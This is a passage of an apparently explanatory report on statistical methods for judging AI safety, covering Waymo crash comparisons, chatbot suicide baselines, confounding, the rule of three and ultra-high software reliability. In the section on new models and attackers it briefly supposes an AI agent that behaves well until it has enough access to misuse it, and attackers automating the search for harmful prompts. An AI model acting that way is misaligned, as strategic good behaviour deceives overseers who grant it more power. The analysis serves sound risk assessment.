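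Professional drivers may be the most relevant baseline, since robotaxis compete with taxis and Uber. Jang notes that Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised and driverless autonomous cars. But Waymo points out that no public source gives both crashes and miles for professional drivers across a range of crash severities. Trained employees in the first Swiss Re study had a third fewer property claims than ordinary drivers, which suggests that professionals would be harder to beat. Professionals would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's.

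### The Waymo crash studies

Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. The second (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

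The human benchmarks come from a separate paper by Scanlon and colleagues (2024), with later adjustments. The researchers build them as follows:

1. They take police crash records and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.
3. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes.
4. They weight small areas by how much Waymo drives in each, as in the formula above.
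5. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.

The Waymo crashes come from the company's reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The researchers leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stopped strangely and two other cars hit each other while avoiding it, the comparison would miss that crash.

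The table below gives the results up to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and mileage. The intervals use the Poisson method and treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in that rate.

| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
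| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

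Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. This fits Teoh and colleagues' earlier finding that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end others but still get rear-ended.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful test. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an early 2026 article in The Argument, describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the motorcyclist.

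Any fatal crash in Waymo's results must be among the three in the table's first row, unless Waymo couldn't get the police report. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo were no safer than those drivers, it would still have about a 15% chance of three or fewer. The fatal crashes alone can't show that Waymo saves lives, though the other results make it likely that it does.

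These deaths are also easy to count in a misleading way. The Argument was responding to a Bloomberg article by David Zipper, which argued that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than people. Zipper compared Waymo's miles per fatal crash with human drivers' miles per death, which makes any fleet look worse because most fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death but only about 56 million for each time a driver is involved in a fatal crash. By September 2025, Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, which is worse than the first human figure but better than the second.

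Koopman suggests dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. That method gives Waymo 1/3 + 1/7 of a death, or just under half, compared with about 1.6 expected over the same distance. Both comparisons favor Waymo slightly, and one more crash could change either.

### Crashes the police never hear about

Waymo has to report minor contact that a human driver might never mention to anyone. Police files are a poor match for those reports, because about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, according to estimates by NHTSA that Waymo cites. Waymo corrects the human injury rate upwards:

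**corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)**

Dividing the police-reported rate of about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles by 0.68 gives the published baseline of 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage is smaller but remains in every city.

| Place | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate with correction | Reduction | Human rate without correction | Reduction |
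|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 2.56 | 74% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 4.56 | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.69 | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 2.21 | 76% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 4.38 | 81% |

The uncorrected figures probably make Waymo look worse than it is, because they count every injury alleged after a Waymo crash but count human drivers' injury crashes only if they were reported to the police. But the correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and drivers in Los Angeles may not report crashes as often as drivers in Phoenix. The case for Waymo doesn't depend on this correction, because the serious injury and airbag results don't use it.

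Teoh and colleagues removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported human crashes. Their 68% reduction has a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes they found 81% fewer, close to Waymo's own result. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, but the decision is still subjective. As a check, they looked at whether federal reports mentioned the police, who were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. The sorting therefore seems reasonable but far from exact.

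The human injury rates in the two studies differ most for San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human injury rate for Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same rate that Teoh and colleagues found, but its rate for San Francisco is 4.56, compared with their 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. The years also differ, but location probably explains most of the gap. If so, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's city driving with human driving that included many easier suburban miles, and their estimated reduction of 35% in all reportable San Francisco crashes is too low.

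Streetsblog USA (2026) raises the possibility that police practice also lowered that figure. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the San Francisco police data but 29% in Phoenix, and San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes. If San Francisco's share were the same as Phoenix's, the total human rate would be about 4.4 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 65%. Some of the difference in shares comes from reporting rules, since Arizona requires a report for damage above $300 and California only above $1,000.

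### Criticisms of the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* measures how much this might matter, using 167 driverless crashes, from several companies, that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

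We can use these figures to test Waymo's result. If the crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with riders, injury crashes would rise by 56%, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. If we also remove the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls to 59%. This test is crude, because trips with passengers may take different routes and happen at different times than empty trips. But the reduction is still large under two assumptions unfavorable to Waymo. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

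Another complaint is that the analyses lack independence. Henry Liu, an expert quoted by Zipper, had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis and said that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash data and that the journalist Timothy Lee's team regularly checks the crash reports and has occasionally found errors. (The article's writer discloses that their wife works at Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.) Teoh and colleagues' study, published months later, addresses much of Liu's complaint, though it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. According to IIHS, its president, David Harkey, said the result showed greater safety "on a limited scale".

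CleanTechnica (2025) argues that autonomous driving needs billions of miles in more varied conditions before anyone can call it proven. That is a fair point about snow, freeways and deaths. It is less convincing for injuries on the streets where Waymo already drives, because the counts there, 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, are large enough to support a comparison. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* called the company's claim to be saving lives disingenuous because it didn't yet have the miles to support it. The evidence on serious injuries has become much stronger since, but there is still little evidence on deaths.

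Matching by place also doesn't account for time of day or speed limit. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so matching by time of day might make Waymo look better. But 48% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. If Waymo does more of its driving on slow roads, those roads may explain some of its reduction in severe crashes. Official mileage figures don't break human driving down by hour or speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for either.

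None of these results apply to other companies, most of which don't publish their miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares vehicles' roles in crashes. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles across all human drivers must be 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Without the dominant operator it was 0.14, but the other companies have so little data that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

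This method, called quasi-induced exposure, assumes that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and gets hit more often, its ratio of striking to being struck will look too good. The method also can't show how often a company's cars crash, only whether they tend to be the ones that run into others.

### Coincidence and chatbots

The first step in assessing chatbots is to estimate how much harm would happen to their users by coincidence. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million users with the same risk as everyone else, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or 38 a day, even if the chatbot has no effect. Many will have used it within hours of their deaths, simply because they used it most days. The fact that someone used a chatbot shortly before dying is therefore weak evidence by itself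 that the chatbot contributed to the death, though what it wrote in that conversation can be much stronger evidence.

Vaccine safety offices deal with the same problem when they give a vaccine to millions of people, some of whom were about to fall ill anyway. They use observed-versus-expected analysis:

**expected cases = number of people × background rate × time observed**

Suppose 10 million people get a vaccine, and an illness normally strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year. In the 42 days after vaccination, we would expect about 115 cases by coincidence. If doctors find 120, there is no sign of a problem, but 300 would call for an urgent investigation of the vaccine.

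In 2021, Pottegård and colleagues used this method on about 281,000 people in Denmark and Norway who had received AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. They found 59 people with blood clots in the veins, compared with 30 expected. Clots in the veins of the brain were about 20 times as common as expected, though the extra cases were only 2.5 per 100,000 vaccinations. Such a small increase can stand out when the harm hardly ever happens otherwise. Suicide is much more common, so a chatbot could contribute to hundreds of deaths without the total looking unusual.

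The Danish and Norwegian researchers could find nearly every case in national health registers, but the known chatbot cases come from lawsuits and news reports. The AIID had six US self-harm cases for 2025, and comparing six with 14,000 would absurdly suggest that chatbots prevent almost all suicides. A fair comparison would have to include all suicides among users, whether or not anyone suspected the chatbot. That would require matching account records with death records, presumably by an independent body that could protect users' privacy.

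Even with a complete count of deaths, we would be uncertain how many would have occurred without the chatbot. Chance is a small problem, because a Poisson count of 14,000 has a standard deviation of only 118. A 5% increase would mean 700 extra deaths, about six standard deviations. But suppose the users' background rate is 13 per 100,000 rather than the national 14, because they are younger or better off than average. Then only 13,000 deaths would occur without the chatbot. If it caused 700 more, the total would be 13,700, and an analyst who used the national rate to predict 14,000 would conclude that the chatbot had saved 300 lives.

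Matching users to the population by age and sex would help a lot, since American men die by suicide about four times as often as women, but it would leave the differences that matter most. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or in despair, so their risk was high before they started. The national suicide rate is far too low a baseline for the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning. Other people may be too ill to use a chatbot much, which would make users look healthier than non-users.

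### Evidence of cause

Comparing light and heavy users can't by itself show that a chatbot causes harm. Heavy users would fare worse if the chatbot harmed people, but also if distress led people to use it more. The order of events helps somewhat. The chatbot is a more plausible cause if a person's condition worsened only after their use increased than if they were already getting worse.

Researchers can also compare each person with themselves. They might count someone's emergency visits for self-harm in the weeks after they start using a companion chatbot heavily, and compare them with the same person's other weeks. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a history of depression, but a crisis that caused both the heavy use and the visit would still bias the result. The method works better for nonfatal injuries than for deaths, because a person who dies has no later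 weeks to compare.

A staggered release removes more of the problem, because the developer rather than the user decides who gets the product first. Suppose that a chatbot launches in some regions a year before others. In the early regions, emergency visits for self-harm rise from 200 to 212 per 100,000 people, and in the late regions they rise from 190 to 194. The estimated effect is the difference between the changes:

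**effect = (212 − 200) − (194 − 190) = 8 per 100,000**

This estimate is valid only if, without the chatbot, visits would have risen equally in both groups. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the launch, though that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed parallel.

The best evidence would probably come from comparing versions of a model. Developers often release an update gradually, and if they choose at random who receives it first, the two groups of users should differ only in the model they use. But serious harms are rare. If 10 million people use each version for a month, we would expect about 117 suicides in each group. A version that raised the risk by 20% would add about 23, but the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of 15 from chance alone, so the experiment could easily miss the effect. Emergency visits and calls to crisis lines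 are more common, so an experiment could detect a change in them sooner.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot shows which is safer, but not whether either is safer than having no chatbot. The comparison also requires the developer's cooperation, because outsiders usually don't know which users had which version.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When an experiment isn't possible, someone can always object that a hidden difference between the groups explains the result. Such a difference is called a confounder. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a confounder would have to be. If one group has RR times the risk of the other, and RR is above 1, then

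**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

Suppose heavy users of a chatbot harm themselves twice as often as light users, after researchers adjust for age and sex. The E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. A confounder could explain the whole difference if it made people 3.4 times as likely to be heavy users and 3.4 times as likely to harm themselves, but not if both effects were smaller.

A confounder with a very strong link on one side needs a weaker link on the other. If it is a times as common among heavy users and multiplies the risk of self-harm by b, the largest risk ratio it can create is

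**a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)**

If depression raises the risk of self-harm tenfold and is at least 2.25 times as common among heavy users, it can create a risk ratio of 2 (2.25 × 10 ÷ 11.25 = 2). Such a difference in depression rates is entirely plausible, so a doubling of self-harm among heavy users would be poor evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

For reductions, the formula uses the inverse of the risk ratio. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.18 times the human rate, so RR becomes 5.6 and the E-value is 10.7. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the E-value is 7.1. The 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found has an E-value of 5.7. Beyond what the researchers already matched, it is hard to think of a feature of the roads or the time of day that could be linked that strongly to both the kind of driver and crash risk. The 35% reduction in San Francisco has an E-value of only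 2.4, and a difference between city and suburban streets could be linked that strongly to both.

An E-value can be high even when the counts are wrong, for example because police miss half of the crashes or a company misreports its miles. For studies that use incident databases, Srivastava and Sah suggest Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, an older, related method. Uneven reporting is likely to be a bigger problem in those databases than confounding.

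### Harm avoided

All of these comparisons depend on what people would have done without the AI. Waymo's baseline assumes that a human driver would have covered the same miles, but some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home. The general measure is

**net harm = harm with the AI − harm that would have occurred without it**

Suppose a mile in a human-driven car carries 1 unit of risk and a mile by train carries a twentieth of that. Of every 100 robotaxi miles, suppose 60 replace miles in human-driven cars, 20 replace train miles, and 20 are trips nobody would otherwise have taken. If the 100 robotaxi miles carry 18 units of risk, they replace travel that would have carried 61. The reduction is about 70%, rather than the 82% we would get by comparing robotaxis with human-driven cars mile for mile.

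Waymo argues that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The arithmetic is wrong, though correcting it usually strengthens Waymo's case. At 18% of the human risk per mile, 5.6 robotaxi miles could replace each human-driven mile before injuries increased. The Argument accepts that robotaxis may draw people away from safer trains but treats this as a separate question from Waymo's safety record. That makes sense for judging the driving software, but a city deciding how many robotaxis to allow has to consider both.

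For a chatbot, the alternative might be a friend, a crisis line, a web search or nothing. Imagine that a million people in distress use a chatbot, which contributes to 50 suicide attempts and prevents 80, for a net effect of 30 fewer attempts. An incident database could record at most the 50, because people don't file reports about attempts that never happened. Counting incidents therefore can't show whether the chatbot does more harm than good. An observed-versus-expected analysis could in principle show this, since prevented attempts lower the observed total.

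The answer also depends on what people would have used instead of the chatbot. If the same people would have called a crisis line that prevented 100 suicide attempts and caused none, the chatbot is worse than the crisis line, even though it is better than nothing.

Net harm is the right measure for deciding whether a product should be available, but not for a court deciding whether a company owes a family compensation, because helping 80 people doesn't make up for giving someone else a reckless answer. A developer could also use net harm as an excuse to leave a fault in place. If 30 of the 50 attempts come from a fault that engineers could fix without losing any of the benefit, the useful comparison is with the repaired chatbot. And if the people helped are mostly adults while those harmed are mostly teenagers, a regulator might reasonably allow the chatbot for adults and restrict it for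 teenagers.

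## What a record without disasters can prove

No AI system is known to have caused a disaster on the scale of thousands of deaths. An analyst can't estimate a rate from a count of zero, but can calculate the highest rate at which a record without disasters would be unsurprising. This upper limit falls as people use the system more without a disaster, provided that future use resembles past use.

### The rule of three

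Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance p of causing a disaster, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of no disaster in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the rule of three. Kaur's 520 harmless trials give 3 ÷ 520, or just under 0.6%. (The interval for Waymo's zero injury claims used 3.7 instead of 3, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

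The rule of three gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that someone would have recorded any harm that occurred. If the reporting probability is r, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × r). A fatal crash almost always gets recorded, so r is close to 1. If people report only 1% of harms from a chatbot, a million conversations with no reported harm give the same bound as 10,000 conversations with full reporting.

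### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher benchmark of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the required distance to about 224 million miles.

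When Waymo's fleet was much smaller, Koopman estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than the average American driver. The fleet then grew quickly, and by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo's cars were, however, in at least two fatal crashes over those miles, and at most three if its severity data are complete. Each fatal crash means replacing the 3 in the rule with a larger number. The table uses the rate for human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every driver in a crash.

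| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short with two fatal crashes and well short with three. According to Jang, the company had driven 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so it was adding roughly 17 million a month. At that pace, and with no further fatal crash, it would pass 352 million towards the end of 2026. (An analyst who keeps checking until the fleet passes will wrongly approve a bad one more than 5% of the time.)

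Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far more driving. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing if its death rate really is that much lower. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at Waymo's recent pace, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion.

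A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need far fewer miles. Using exact Poisson probabilities, it would have an 87% chance of passing after about 580 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is fair for large improvements but hardly affects the 11 billion figure, which corresponds to about 99 expected deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

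Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 test cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant asked why anyone would stop at 100. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but the precision comes from observing about 96 deaths, so the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone had measured it accurately.

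### Conversations and calendar years

After a billion conversations without a disaster, a chatbot's disaster rate could still be 3 per billion. If people hold 2.5 billion conversations a day, that allows 7.5 disasters a day. A clean year at that volume brings the bound down to about 3.3 per trillion conversations, which sounds much better but still allows 3 disasters a year. More use gives more evidence per conversation, but it also creates more conversations in which a disaster could happen. The two effects cancel:

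**bound on disasters expected next year = 3 × next year's use ÷ use so far**

After three years of constant use without a disaster, the bound is 1 disaster a year. If use doubles every year, the three years contain 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units of use and the fourth contains 8, so the bound for the fourth year is 3.4 disasters. A record without disasters is therefore less reassuring for a product whose use is growing quickly than for one with steady use.

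A bound of one disaster a year isn't very comforting, since a system with that rate has a 63% chance of at least one in the next year. Showing that disasters happen less than once a century would take 300 years without one, at constant use. Three years without a disaster also do little to distinguish moderate risks from small ones. The chance of such a record is 74% if disasters come once a decade on average, and 97% if they come once a century. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 57% probability.

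### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before chatbot developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

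Their question was how much failure-free operation it takes to believe that software meets such a requirement. For someone who starts with no particular view of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure,

**chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

If t equals t₀, the probability of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of another billion require a billion clean hours, which would take a single machine 114,000 years.

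Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

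Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. The wait grows because frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

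These waiting times apply to testing before release. If a billion people each used an AI assistant for an hour a week, their use would total 52 billion hours a year, more than five times Butler and Finelli's 10 billion. But at one disaster per billion hours, they would have 52 disasters a year. A system with so many users has to be much more reliable per hour than an airliner's software, and its users have to take the risk while the evidence is being collected.

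There is no fixed limit to what testing can show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the hard numerical limits that others had attributed to them. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubts had become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. The same doubts apply to tests in which one language model grades another.

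### Adding evidence from before release

Nobody has to judge a system by its operating record alone. Engineers also have simulations, design reviews and experience with earlier systems. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the record. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, prior evidence counts as an imaginary record of a events in b miles. After x real events in t miles,

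**expected rate = (a + x) ÷ (b + t)**

Suppose two analysts estimate Waymo's fatal crash rate. One is impressed by the company's simulations and counts them as equivalent to observing 1 fatal crash in 100 million miles. The other expects more crashes and starts with 4 in 100 million. Both then add the real record, cautiously assuming 3 fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
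|---|---|---|
| Prior evidence | 1 in 100 million miles | 4 in 100 million miles |
| Chance that Waymo's rate is below the human one, before seeing the record | 89% | 18% |
| Combined evidence | 4 in 371 million miles | 7 in 371 million miles |
| Expected rate per 100 million miles | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Chance that Waymo's rate is below the human one, after seeing the record | 96% | 71% |

The analysts began far apart and now both think Waymo is probably safer, though the sceptic is far from sure. The method works here because the real miles outweigh the imaginary ones. For rarer failures, the initial belief outweighs the data. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude from this that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, someone must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. The test adds only four percentage points,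 so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the reasons for the initial belief.

A developer's track record is one possible reason to expect its next model to meet the safety requirement. If all n of its earlier models met it, and we start with no view of how often the developer succeeds, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would give 90%. The remaining 10% chance of falling short is far too high if falling short could mean a disaster. The formula also treats the new model as the same kind as the earlier ones, but developers release new models largely because those models can do more.

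Better prior evidence can come from designing a system so that people can check it. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the structure of a system can lead to a simple calculation of its risk. The idea is to back up a complex main system with a guard so simple that it may have no faults at all. Then

**chance of failure ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the guard has any fault**

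If an AI agent makes a ruinous payment once in 10,000 attempts, and engineers are 99% sure that a fixed spending cap is free of faults, the chance of a ruinous payment is at most one in a million per attempt. A cap suits payments because software can reliably compare an amount with a limit. No comparably simple check can detect bad medical advice or an attempt to manipulate someone.

### New models, shared flaws and attackers

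All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini stated this assumption explicitly in a message defending Kalra and Paddock's argument (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The assumption is roughly true of a valve in a power station, but AI systems violate it in at least four ways.

Developers keep replacing their models. If a company releases a new one every six months and only the current model's record counts, the upper bound on its disaster rate never falls below 6 a year at constant use. Discarding the old model's record is too strict when the new model is similar. An analyst can count part of that record as prior evidence, but nobody knows how large that part should be. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that even a single repair added no new fault, other than running the software for a long time, because the damage from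 a bad repair has no upper limit. Retraining a model can change much more than a repair does.

Copies of one model also share its flaws. A million AI assistants might each have a one in a million chance per day of deleting their user's files. If they fail independently, about one user a day loses files, and a month without a loss is practically impossible. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, there is a one in a million chance each day that everyone loses their files. The average loss is the same, but the second system has a 99.997% chance of a month without a loss. For a flaw like this, a million assistants running for a day provide one trial instead of a million.

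Having different systems check each other helps less than it seems to. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three separately written programs that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million votes. The chance that a majority fails within an hour is about one in 100 million if their errors are independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they aren't. Showing that the errors are independent would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Programs also tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for all of them. The problem is probably worse for AI models that learned from much of the same text.

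Attackers search for inputs that cause failure, which violates the rule of three's assumption that past uses are a random sample of future ones. Suppose one ordinary conversation in a trillion would make a model reveal how to build a weapon. Ten billion conversations would have a 99% chance of containing no such case. An attacker with an automated search might find a working prompt in an afternoon and share it, and the rate would jump overnight. Attackers may also not have tried very hard yet. They have little reason to attack an agent that can only book restaurants, so its clean record is weak evidence of what will happen once it can move money.

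Some failures need a trigger that hasn't occurred yet. Suppose trading agents were certain to cause a disaster in a banking crisis, and such a crisis had a 5% chance of starting in any year. There would be an 86% chance of three years without a crisis, and the agents' record for those years would show no such disaster. A milder example occurred in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stalled around the city, and the company suspended its service.

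The worst kind of trigger is an increase in what the AI can do. If an AI agent would misuse its access only when it had enough to succeed, we should expect years of good behaviour while its permissions were limited. The record would look best just before people used it to justify giving the agent more power.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, raise a more philosophical problem. They argue that people who estimate the risk of extinction from the Earth's past, for example from asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, will underestimate it, because nobody is left to study a history that ended in extinction. Let p be the chance that a certain disaster happened in our past and s the chance that observers exist today if it did. Among all possible histories with observers, the share that include the disaster is

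p × s ÷ (1 − p + p × s)

If p is 50% and s is 10%, observers would find traces of the disaster in only 9% of their histories, though it happens in half of all histories. If s is zero, they never find any traces, however large p is. By this argument, the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone is no evidence that it won't.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this effect doesn't bias risk estimates. A story from the philosopher John Leslie shows why one might agree. A prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, since that would make survival much more likely. In the same way, our own survival can be evidence that the risk is low, because the chance of surviving, 1 − p, is higher when it is. Using that probability gives the ordinary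 rule of three again. The bias appears only if the analyst takes our existence for granted before looking at the record.

The critics seem to have the better argument, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The dispute makes little practical difference for AI, because it concerns disasters that leave few or no observers. On either view, a few years without such a disaster are very weak evidence about how likely one is.

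Ordinary survivorship bias matters more, because companies disappear after bad accidents. Cruise left the robotaxi market after its October 2023 accident, so an analyst who studies only today's operators will find a cleaner record than the industry has. Suppose ten companies each have a 20% chance of a ruinous accident in their first five years and close if it happens. On average, eight remain, none of which has had a ruinous accident, but the next company to start still faces a 20% risk.

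### Where a clean record is informative

An analyst can check whether a clean record is informative by multiplying the highest acceptable rate by the independent exposure so far, and by the reporting probability if that is well below 1. If the result is 3 or more, a clean record shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the acceptable one. If the result is far below 1, the record would probably be clean whether or not the system was acceptable. The acceptable rates below are illustrative, and the two Waymo rows show the chance of zero crashes even though Waymo's actual counts aren't zero.

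| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Exposure | Records expected at that rate | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash involving a Waymo car | The human rate, 3.77 per million miles | 271 million miles | 1,024 | Practically zero |
| Fatal crash involving a Waymo car | The human rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles | 271 million miles | 6 | 0.3% |
| Injury from a chatbot's advice, with 1% reported | 1 per million conversations | 1 billion conversations | 10 | 0.005% |
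| Software fault that makes a whole robotaxi fleet crash at once | 1 per 100 years | 6 years | 0.06 | 94% |
| AI-caused disaster that kills thousands | 1 per 1,000 years | 4 years | 0.004 | 99.6% |

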